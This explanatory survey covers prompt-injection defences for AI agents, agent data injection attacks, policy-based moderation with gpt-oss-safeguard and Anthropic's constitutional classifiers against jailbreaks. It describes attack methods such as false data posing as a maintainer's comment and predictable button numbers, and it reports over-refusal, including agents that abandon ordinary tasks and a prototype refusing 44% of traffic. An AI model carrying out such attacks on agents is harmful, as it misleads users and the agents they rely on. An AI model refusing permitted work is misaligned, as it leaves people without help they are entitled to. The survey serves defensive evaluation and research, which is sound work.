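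PIPETTE uses the same grade as part of its reward. An injection earns extra reward if it succeeds and the strategies already in the collection do not explain it well. The researchers update the collection every 25 training steps, so a new strategy stops earning the extra reward once it becomes familiar. PIPETTE's score eventually reached about 0.60. But nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the researchers do not claim that variety explains the whole difference in protection.

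OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, which is encouraging. But prioritizing attacks that currently succeed does not by itself guarantee variety, and OpenAI published no measure of how many different strategies its collection covers.

### Agents that stop at anything suspicious

A model can resist a jailbreak by refusing the request. In an indirect injection attack, however, the user's request is legitimate, and the agent has to complete it using the same email or page that contains the injection. An agent that stops whenever it sees anything resembling an instruction will do well in an attack test but be of little use to the user.

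Some of the retrained models came close to this. On 97 ordinary tasks with no attack, the Llama model completed 39 before retraining and only 15 after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. After reinforcement learning on the same attacks, it completed 29. He and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that the reward is a single score for the whole task. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway scores zero, just like one that obeys the attacker, although the two need different corrections.

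The full PIPETTE method trains the agent to make two checks before it acts. It looks for any attempt in the latest retrieved text to redirect the task, and it verifies that each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Training also scores every token the agent writes:

token score = log [P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it)]

P is the probability the model assigns to the token. A positive score means the token was more likely when the researchers had told the model to ignore the injection, and training then makes the token more likely in general. This works only during training, when the researchers know which text they injected.

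With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before training, and Llama completed 40, up from 39. Two larger models each completed one fewer. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance, so PIPETTE probably caused no large loss in performance on ordinary tasks. The three models tested against about 250 adaptive attempts per task each failed on between zero and four of the 40 hard tasks. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, had failed on 37 before training.

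An outside filter can show the opposite pattern, doing well on clean tasks and poorly under attack. The next table covers Qwen3-4B on 420 pairs of user and attacker tasks, under one fixed kind of attack, ChatInject. PromptGuard is Meta's injection classifier. In CaMeL, one model plans the actions from the user's request alone, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted content.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed with no attack |
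|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard let only one attack in 420 succeed, the best result in the table. But when it flags a text, the agent loses the whole text, including the part the user needed. Under attack, the agent completed about half as many tasks as it did with no defence. A developer who measured only attack success and performance on clean tasks would miss this, because PromptGuard does well on both. Someone who only wants to disrupt the agent can exploit this by planting text that the filter will catch.

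PIPETTE's figures come from its designers, who tested models of at most 27 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3.6-27B, completed fewer of users' tasks under adaptive attack after training, with the rate falling from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

### False data instead of false instructions

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a software project's maintainer recommended. A stranger posts a comment on the project's page, and the agent mistakes part of it for a comment by the maintainer. It then runs the stranger's command as part of the task the user gave it, without any instruction to abandon that task.

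Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. An agent reads some content that outsiders can write, such as the body of an email, and some data that comes from the software itself, such as the sender's address, the identifier of a button, or the record of what the agent has already done. A language model has no strict rule that keeps these two apart, just as it has none for instructions and data, so an attacker can write content that passes for the software's own data.

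In AgentDojo, standard attacks that gave GPT-5.2 false instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while attacks that gave it false data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the instruction attacks were already public and the data attacks were new. Adaptive instruction attacks would probably have succeeded more often. Still, the model's resistance to false instructions clearly did not extend to false data.

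The kind of training OpenAI describes teaches a model to ignore instructions from the wrong source and follow the user's intent. An agent misled by false data is still trying to do what the user intended. Nobody has tested PIPETTE against this attack, but its second check would probably approve the stranger's command, because the user authorised the agent to apply a fix. Classifiers also have difficulty with false data. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks.

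Atlas did resist one version of the attack because it gives each page element a random code, a design choice unrelated to retraining. Several other browser agents number the buttons and links on a page in order, so an attacker can predict the number of a "Buy Now" button and attach it to a harmless description. Choi and colleagues used this method successfully against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. In their separate test on web pages, random codes reduced the success rate to zero for all six models when the attacker did not know the code. The rate rose to between 60% and 100% when the attacker knew it, so the protection depends on keeping the codes unpredictable.

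Random codes also do not stop an attacker from adding a false entry to a list that the agent reads as a whole, such as a transaction in a bank statement. In the AgentDojo test, they reduced the success rate of data attacks only to 28.7%. Strictly tracking where each piece of data came from reduced it to zero, but the agent then completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks instead of 86.5%.

### How far confirmation helps

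A confirmation request would work well against the resignation letter. A user who had asked for an out-of-office reply and saw a resignation letter instead would almost certainly refuse to send it, because the difference is obvious even without technical knowledge.

With false data, the action looks like the one the user wanted. The three coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ask for approval before running a command. Each showed the user a justification based on the same false data that had misled the model, for instance that the maintainer had recommended the command. Claude in Chrome asked for approval to click on something, but did not name the element or give a reason. The researchers did not test how often real users would approve these requests, but the messages seem to contain nothing that would have warned them.

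A second model that reviews the agent's actions did little better. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred 14 to a human. It gave the right reason for only one of the 14 referrals, so the human would usually have checked for the wrong problem.

Confirmation therefore helps most when ordinary code writes the confirmation message from facts the model cannot alter. For an email, these are the recipient and the full text. For a click, the message should give the button's label, which would have exposed a hidden purchase. For a command copied from a comment, the code could show the author's name as the website records it.

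If an agent does not ask users before it acts, they may never learn that anything went wrong. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest in which attackers tried to make an agent do harm without leaving a trace in its final answer, which is usually all a user reads.

### Verifying a repair when runs vary

As with any regression test, a single safe run after retraining proves little, so the operator has to estimate a rate. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

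(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With no successes in 300 trials, the operator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. When no trial succeeds, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. A single success in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 trials consist of 30 injections run ten times each, and the agent nearly always responds to a given injection in the same way, the test contains little more information than 30 trials, and the upper bound is closer to 10%. Most of the trials should therefore use different injections, with a smaller share for repeated runs.

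The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If all 300 came from the tool that supplied the training attacks, the result covers only that tool's attacks. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most of twelve published defences let more than 90% of attacks through once attackers adapted to them, although the majority had first reported rates near zero. A convincing check therefore includes a new search for attacks against the repaired version. PIPETTE's agents faced such a search, but only from a small attacker model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a search with a larger budget might find more attacks.

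The old version needs the same test. If it failed 40% of the time and the new one never fails in 300 trials, the repair clearly made a difference. But if the old version's failure rate was already 1%, it too would have had a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

Finally, the operator should measure how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, with and without an attack present, and use enough tasks to detect small losses. With 97 tasks and a completion rate of about 62%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. That is too wide to detect a loss of one task in twenty, which many users would notice.

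### Injection figures in recent system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The figures below come from different tests, so they are not a ranking of the two companies.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect attacks, averaged over OpenAI's test environments | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
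| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from an August 2026 update to the card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. They are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the odds of a breach in real use. Sol's indirect rate, which is the relevant one for a browser agent, is about 75 times its direct rate. OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

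The Opus 5 figures appear in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% in Gray Swan's test. Zero in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but by the calculation above, the true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. The result is even weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the article's title goes further than the test supports.

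Safeguards outside the model can change these rates considerably, so a published rate means little unless the company states which safeguards were on. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

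The number of attempts matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78% within eight attempts and neared 100% long before the 200th. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. An average rate hides this difference, and an operator needs to know which of its own tasks are easy to attack.

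Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A model can evidently get better at ignoring injections while getting worse at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic has since released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and thezvi reviews its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

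## gpt-oss-safeguard: judging content against a written policy

Whether an injection worked is usually a question of fact, such as whether the agent sent the resignation letter, but deciding whether an answer violates a content policy more often takes judgement. Policies also differ between applications. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that judges content against whatever policy its operator writes. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

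### Reading the policy, or learning it from examples

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and an item to judge. The item can be a user's message, a model's answer or a whole conversation. The model first writes out its reasoning about which rules apply, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. The verdict can be a single digit, or a category with the numbers of the violated rules and a short explanation. The operator decides what its software does with the verdict.

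The model follows the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict under a given policy matched that of human experts.

To train a conventional classifier, people who know the policy label thousands of examples. The classifier infers the rules from those examples without access to the policy itself, and sometimes infers them wrongly, as Akinrele and Gowda's injection detectors did. If the policy changes, people have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard they edit the written policy.

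An operator can also put past decisions into a model's prompt as examples and let it generalise from them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a written policy on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only 27 of the posts were harmful, so a single missed post changes F1 by about 0.02, and the two results are effectively equal. But with the examples, the commercial models took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text, and it did not train a classifier on the examples.

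Some safety models hardly respond to a new policy. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on fixed categories of harm, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. Llama Guard still scored lower than the general model when given the full Bluesky policy.

### OpenAI's tests and stated limits

The figures below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, the model judged each text against several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The other two tests used a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public collection of users' messages to a chatbot.

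| Model | All policies correct | 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates the models' accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI does not say how many policies each text had, but if there were five and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean the model judged about 86% of individual policies correctly. With ten policies, it would be about 93%. The last two rows are the general models from which OpenAI made the safeguard models, so the extra training clearly helped. It helped most on OpenAI's own policies, which is a reason to want independent tests.

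OpenAI states two limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the model, so training one may be worthwhile for a complex risk that will not change much. The model is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers with high recall to choose which content to send to Safety Reasoner, and sometimes runs it without making the user wait for the result. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

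The model's written reasoning can include invented content, such as rules that are not in the policy, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the model applied the rule it cites. The item under review is also untrusted, and its author may include instructions meant to produce a favourable verdict. In one OpenAI test, a user's message tried to make the model produce a phrase that the system message prohibited. The larger safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller in 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the corresponding general models. The test used the models as chatbots, so the rates for content review could be quite different. An operator can measure those rates by planting test injections in the items it submits.

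In March 2026, after releasing the model, OpenAI announced ready-made policies for it in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

### A test with exceptions and conditions

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard on 1,000 conversations written by a language model, each paired with three policies. The first had about 16 rules that a reader could apply separately. The second added about 13 exceptions and conditions, which could excuse a violation or turn a permitted answer into one. The third expressed similar rules in invented terms, to stop models from relying on prior knowledge of safety. A model scored only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation violated, usually five to seven.

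| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

When the rules had exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the whole list right. Its score rose to 42.3% when it was asked about one rule at a time, so it could evidently apply many of the rules individually and failed mainly at combining them. Checking each rule separately takes about 29 runs per conversation instead of one. The test also supplied the relevant context for each rule, which an operator would have to gather.

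The test is harsh in other ways too. The exceptions and conditions add about 1,200 tokens, while OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends 400 to 600 tokens for a whole policy. Other language models chose the reference answers by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of those they checked, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. None of this explains the fall from 38.6% to 2.0%, because GPT-5.5 fell only to 35.3% with the same policies and reference answers. An operator whose policy has many exceptions should probably split it into several short policies.

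### A novelist's question about a poison

The user guide recommends that a policy include definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "usually" and recommends stating which rule prevails in a conflict and when a person should decide. This kind of detail affected results in the Bluesky study, where adding enforcement rules to a bare list of labels roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the share that humans flagged.

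Suppose the operator of a writing assistant adopts this policy:

1. Operational detail means a dose, a source, a method of preparation or a way of avoiding detection that works today.
2. The assistant must not give operational detail about poisoning a person.
3. Fiction, history and medical education may name poisons and describe symptoms and investigations, but may not include operational detail.
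4. Level 0 is no violation. At level 1, the user asked for operational detail and the assistant declined. At level 2, the assistant gave it. At level 3, the conversation points to a real intended victim, whatever the assistant answered.
5. Level 3 overrides the exception in clause 3. If it is unclear whether a victim is real, a person reviews the conversation.

A user writes that her detective novel is set in 1924 and asks which poison's effects a village doctor might have mistaken for heart failure. The assistant names one, describes what the doctor would have seen, and adds that a modern laboratory would detect it easily.

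Clause 3 permits the name and the symptoms, and the answer contains no dose, source or method of preparation. Detection is harder to judge because the plot depends on a murderer who escapes it. But a method that fooled a village doctor in 1924 and would not fool a modern laboratory is not a way of avoiding detection "that works today", so the verdict is level 0.

Suppose someone deletes "that works today" from clause 1 after seeing an answer about an old method that might still work. The clause now covers ways of avoiding detection from any period, so the novelist's answer becomes level 2. Clause 3 no longer helps her, since it excludes operational detail. The edit also catches a student's essay on a Victorian murder trial and a nurse's question about why doctors used to miss such deaths, because the definition applies to every conversation about poison, not only the answer that prompted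 the change.

### Edits that should change nothing

Such an edit takes a minute and applies to the next item the model judges. OpenAI uses this speed with Safety Reasoner, often starting a new product with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns about the risks. The danger is that the new text can take effect without anyone checking it against other cases.

Rewording a policy can change a model's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, then reworded the policy. Three people checked rewordings, and all had to agree that the meaning was the same. The researchers also ran each original prompt three times to measure how often a verdict changes by chance.

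Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front disrupted three of the four main models more than any other rewording that kept the meaning. It reversed 9.1% of verdicts by DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6% by Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7% by GPT-5.4 mini, beyond the reversals expected by chance. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judging model called the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe once the exceptions came first, although none of the exceptions related to the request.

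When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed. All but one of the 516 changes, including those from a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were from unsafe to safe. So the models respond to what a policy means, but they also respond to its layout. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect from rewording beyond chance.

Weng and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, and half the cases in their main dataset had conflicting human labels, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. But for all four main models, rewording changed verdicts on the clear cases more often than expected by chance. Before releasing an edit, an operator should therefore run the old and new texts on the same stored items and have someone read every verdict that changes. The operator should run each text several times, because two runs of an identical prompt disagreed in up to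 6.8% of comparisons in this study.

### What the assessor needs besides the text

The novelist's question can receive every verdict in the policy, depending on what else the assessor knows.

| What else the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | Level 0 |
| She then asks for the dose, and the assistant declines | Level 1 |
| She then asks for the dose, and the assistant gives it | Level 2 |
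| Earlier, she wrote that she wants her own husband dead | Level 3 |

A system that judges each message separately would miss level 3, because the threat and the question are in different messages. The assessor therefore needs the conversation history, or at least the parts that are relevant to the request.

The user's purpose is harder to establish, since anyone can claim to be writing a novel, and models tend to accept such claims too easily. Zhang and colleagues found that a common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even when the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply. Clause 3 therefore depends on what the answer contains, not on who the user claims to be. A real novelist loses little under this rule, because a reader of detective fiction doesn't need the correct dose.

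The deployment's own rules matter as much. A training tool for toxicologists has to discuss doses. An application for teenagers may need to be stricter than the writing assistant, and OpenAI's sample policy for that audience prohibits realistic step-by-step narratives of dangerous activities. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, since one company may permit an agent to send a document and another may forbid it. The exact verb in a rule can also decide a case. If an agent tries to send a document and the tool fails, the agent has broken a rule against attempting to send it but not a rule against sending it.

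Finally, the assessor has to know what the model did. Feng and colleagues warn that a malicious request does not by itself show that an agent violated the policy. WildGuard, a moderation model described in *ExpGuard* (2026), judges separately whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the model refused. An operator that records only "harmful conversation" can't tell whether the model refused or failed to refuse.

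Some cases have no clear verdict, however much the assessor knows. According to *GLiGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard, another moderation model, has a third label, "controversial", for items whose verdict depends on the policy. Feng and colleagues advise keeping human review for decisions with serious consequences.

### When two reviewers disagree

Human reviewers also disagree, and the percentage of items on which they agree can hide how much. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 items, each flags 10, and they agree on 90. Then both flagged the same five items, both passed 85, and each flagged five that the other passed. They agreed on five of the 15 items that at least one of them flagged, or a third.

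Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If each reviewer flagged 10% of items at random, both would flag an item 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers independently labelled each of 4,000 posts, with a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled disagreements. They judged about 30% of the posts harmful, which makes chance agreement about 58%, so the two agreed on roughly 92% of posts. That is only two percentage points more than in the example, but kappa is nearly twice as high because chance agreement is much lower.

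Simple agreement is even less informative on ordinary traffic. If two reviewers each flagged 2.7% of posts, the harmful share in the random sample, they would agree on 94.6% of posts even if they never flagged the same one.

Kappa measures consistency, so two reviewers who misread a clause in the same way will score well. It is most useful for finding unclear wording. If reviewers of the poison policy keep disagreeing about methods from 1924, a third reviewer can settle each case, but only a clearer definition will stop the disagreements. The policy's wording also limits how well a model can perform, because the people who label its training and test data have to interpret the same text.

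### From a flag to a ban and an appeal

A verdict on one item shouldn't by itself decide what happens to an account. Under the poison policy, level 0 needs no action, and the operator might record a level 1 verdict and warn the user only if it recurs. At level 2 the assistant failed, so the operator should fix the assistant first. At level 3 a person should immediately read the whole conversation and may suspend the account.

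Repeated flags are weaker evidence of abuse than they seem. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages has an 8% chance of at least three false flags, provided the errors are independent. They may not be independent, since a novelist who spends a year on a book about poisoning will trigger the same error repeatedly. The reviewer should check whether a user's flags have a common cause before treating them as a pattern of abuse.

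Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic also receives reports from users. It blocks some answers as Claude writes them, and it can warn a user or suspend or terminate an account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists grounds for a ban that include repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and Anthropic's safeguards staff can then investigate.

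The latest figures, for January to June 2026, are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and those for late 2024 are in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.5% |
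| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |

The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gave 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, so most of the increase is recent. Anthropic does not explain the nearly eightfold rise or break down the bans by reason. The rise could come from a campaign against automated sign-ups or a change in enforcement, so it does not show that harmful use grew eightfold.

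The appeals don't show the error rate either. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans, which would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. Many people probably open another account or move to a competitor instead of appealing. If the 10.6% overturn rate among appeals applied to every ban, about 1.2 million bans would be wrong. That figure may be much too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Reviewers can also make mistakes in either direction, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. The rise in the overturn rate from 4.2% to 10.6% could reflect less accurate bans or more careful review.

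An operator could measure the error rate by choosing 1,000 bans at random and giving the evidence to reviewers who do not know the original decision. If they found 50 bans unjustified, the rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Estimating missed violations would require a separate sample of accounts the operator did not ban.

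## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: blocking prohibited content and refusing harmless requests

Anthropic uses a written policy, which it calls a constitution, to generate training examples for classifiers, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads its operator's policy every time it judges an item. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

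The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the prohibited questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise needs correct help with many steps, so a trick that works on one question is of limited use. In their example of a 50-step process, the person has a 95% chance of completing each step with an unguarded model and about a 77% chance with the classifiers in place. The 77% figure is based on the most successful attacker in their tests.

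0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%, but 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0002%

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. People can ask again and correct their mistakes, so the true difference is probably much smaller.

### Training examples from a written list

The constitution for chemical weapons lists prohibited subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry and cleaning products. The classifier also treats a request for a fake ID as harmless because it is designed to detect only content about chemical weapons. Other safeguards have to deal with other crimes.

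A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers translate and reword these examples, rewrite some in the form of known jailbreaks, and add harmless text from contractors. If the policy changes, Claude can write new examples, but the classifier still needs retraining.

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads what the user sends and can block it. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears and estimates, after each token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the application stops the answer.

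When the classifier stops an answer partway through, the user has already read the beginning. Sharma and colleagues therefore cut off blocked answers where the classifier would have stopped them and had a language model check the text before that point. It found harmful text in 117 of about 10,000 attempts, or 1.17%.

Each training example has one label for the whole answer, but the classifier must give a score at every token. Early in training, each token's score counts separately. Later, the researchers gradually replace each token's score with the highest score so far, because once the classifier is deployed, a single high score is enough to end the answer.

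### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bounty programme. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that would make Claude answer ten prohibited questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of that person's reports.

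One report appeared to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. As with EchoLeak, testing the classifier alone would have missed the fault.

The prototype's resistance to attack is less impressive given that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers deliberately prioritized resistance over usefulness and acknowledge that the refusal rate was impractical.

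Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds, and used more training data with more kinds of rewording. It also built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which made them cheaper to run. The new classifiers covered the same broad range of weapons and refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the bounty programme, although nobody in the programme had been trying to defeat the new version.

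The longer list of permitted subjects helped the classifiers catch attacks. When the researchers left out the examples generated from that list, the classifiers were much less resistant to attack at the same limit on false positives. A classifier that confuses cleaning products with weapons gives both high scores, so its operator has to raise the threshold to stop blocking questions about cleaning products, which lets more attacks through. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding subjects that one version refused too often and adding them to the permitted list for the next.

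Other training data made the classifiers worse. The researchers left an automated attack tool's data out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to prohibited subjects. They also found it better to start from a model that had not yet been trained to refuse anything, probably because refusal training gives a model its own idea of what is harmful, which can conflict with the constitution.

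### The automated test

The best-known figures come from a narrower version that covers only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The researchers had kept some types of attack out of the training data. They chose the two thresholds based on performance on what was apparently the same set of jailbreaks, but tuning two numbers on thousands of prompts can't have improved the result much.

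The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, based on Anthropic's prices and a sample of real conversations. They also added 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations that Claude refused, or about 19 in a random sample of 5,000. This version covers fewer weapons than the prototype, so comparing 0.38% with 44% exaggerates the improvement, and the 1.74% figure is the fairer comparison.

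Anthropic calls the increase of 0.38 percentage points statistically insignificant, apparently because the margins of error around the two refusal rates overlap. But a classifier can only add refusals to those Claude makes anyway. If both versions received the same conversations and Claude gave the same answers, the 19 extra refusals are a real increase, and the true increase is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

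### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to defeat the chemical-weapons classifiers in a challenge with eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Nearly 14,000 people tried the challenge, but only 339 passed at least one question. Those 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, less than the bounty participants had spent on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The version that refused fewer harmless requests may therefore have been easier to defeat, but the questions, grading and number of attackers also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive. Anthropic later wrote that a bounty programme had produced one universal jailbreak, which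 matches the public challenge, not the private programme.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a person trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. However, a determined group could spend much longer than a week on a real attack.

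### Learning from one example of an attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had already tested repairing weaknesses as they appear. They noted that outsiders often defeat a new defence within hours of its release, and asked how well an operator could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one or a few examples.

The researchers used six known attack strategies against GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind the input classifier Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, they gave a language model the observed examples and had it generate about 1,000 imitations that asked for other harmful things. They then tried five ways of using the imitations, and retraining the classifier on them worked best.

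Retraining on one example of each attack strategy reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%, and that of variants the classifier had not trained on by 93.6%. The paper reports these reductions as "240-fold" and "15-fold" improvements. About 12% of all attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the full set of imitations.

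Another of the five methods had a language model write text patterns for a filter. The filter did well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on the variants, which is the usual weakness of blocking by pattern.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, and retraining increased them least. The researchers measured these refusals on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, but they had also used WildChat for the harmless training examples. They acknowledge that this overlap probably explains part of the good result, so the result may not hold on other kinds of text, as with Akinrele and Gowda's injection detectors.

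The variants in the experiment were new to the classifier, but nobody had written them in response to its latest update. The experiment also assumed that the operator could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response is inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm, because the first attacker succeeds before the operator has an example to learn from.

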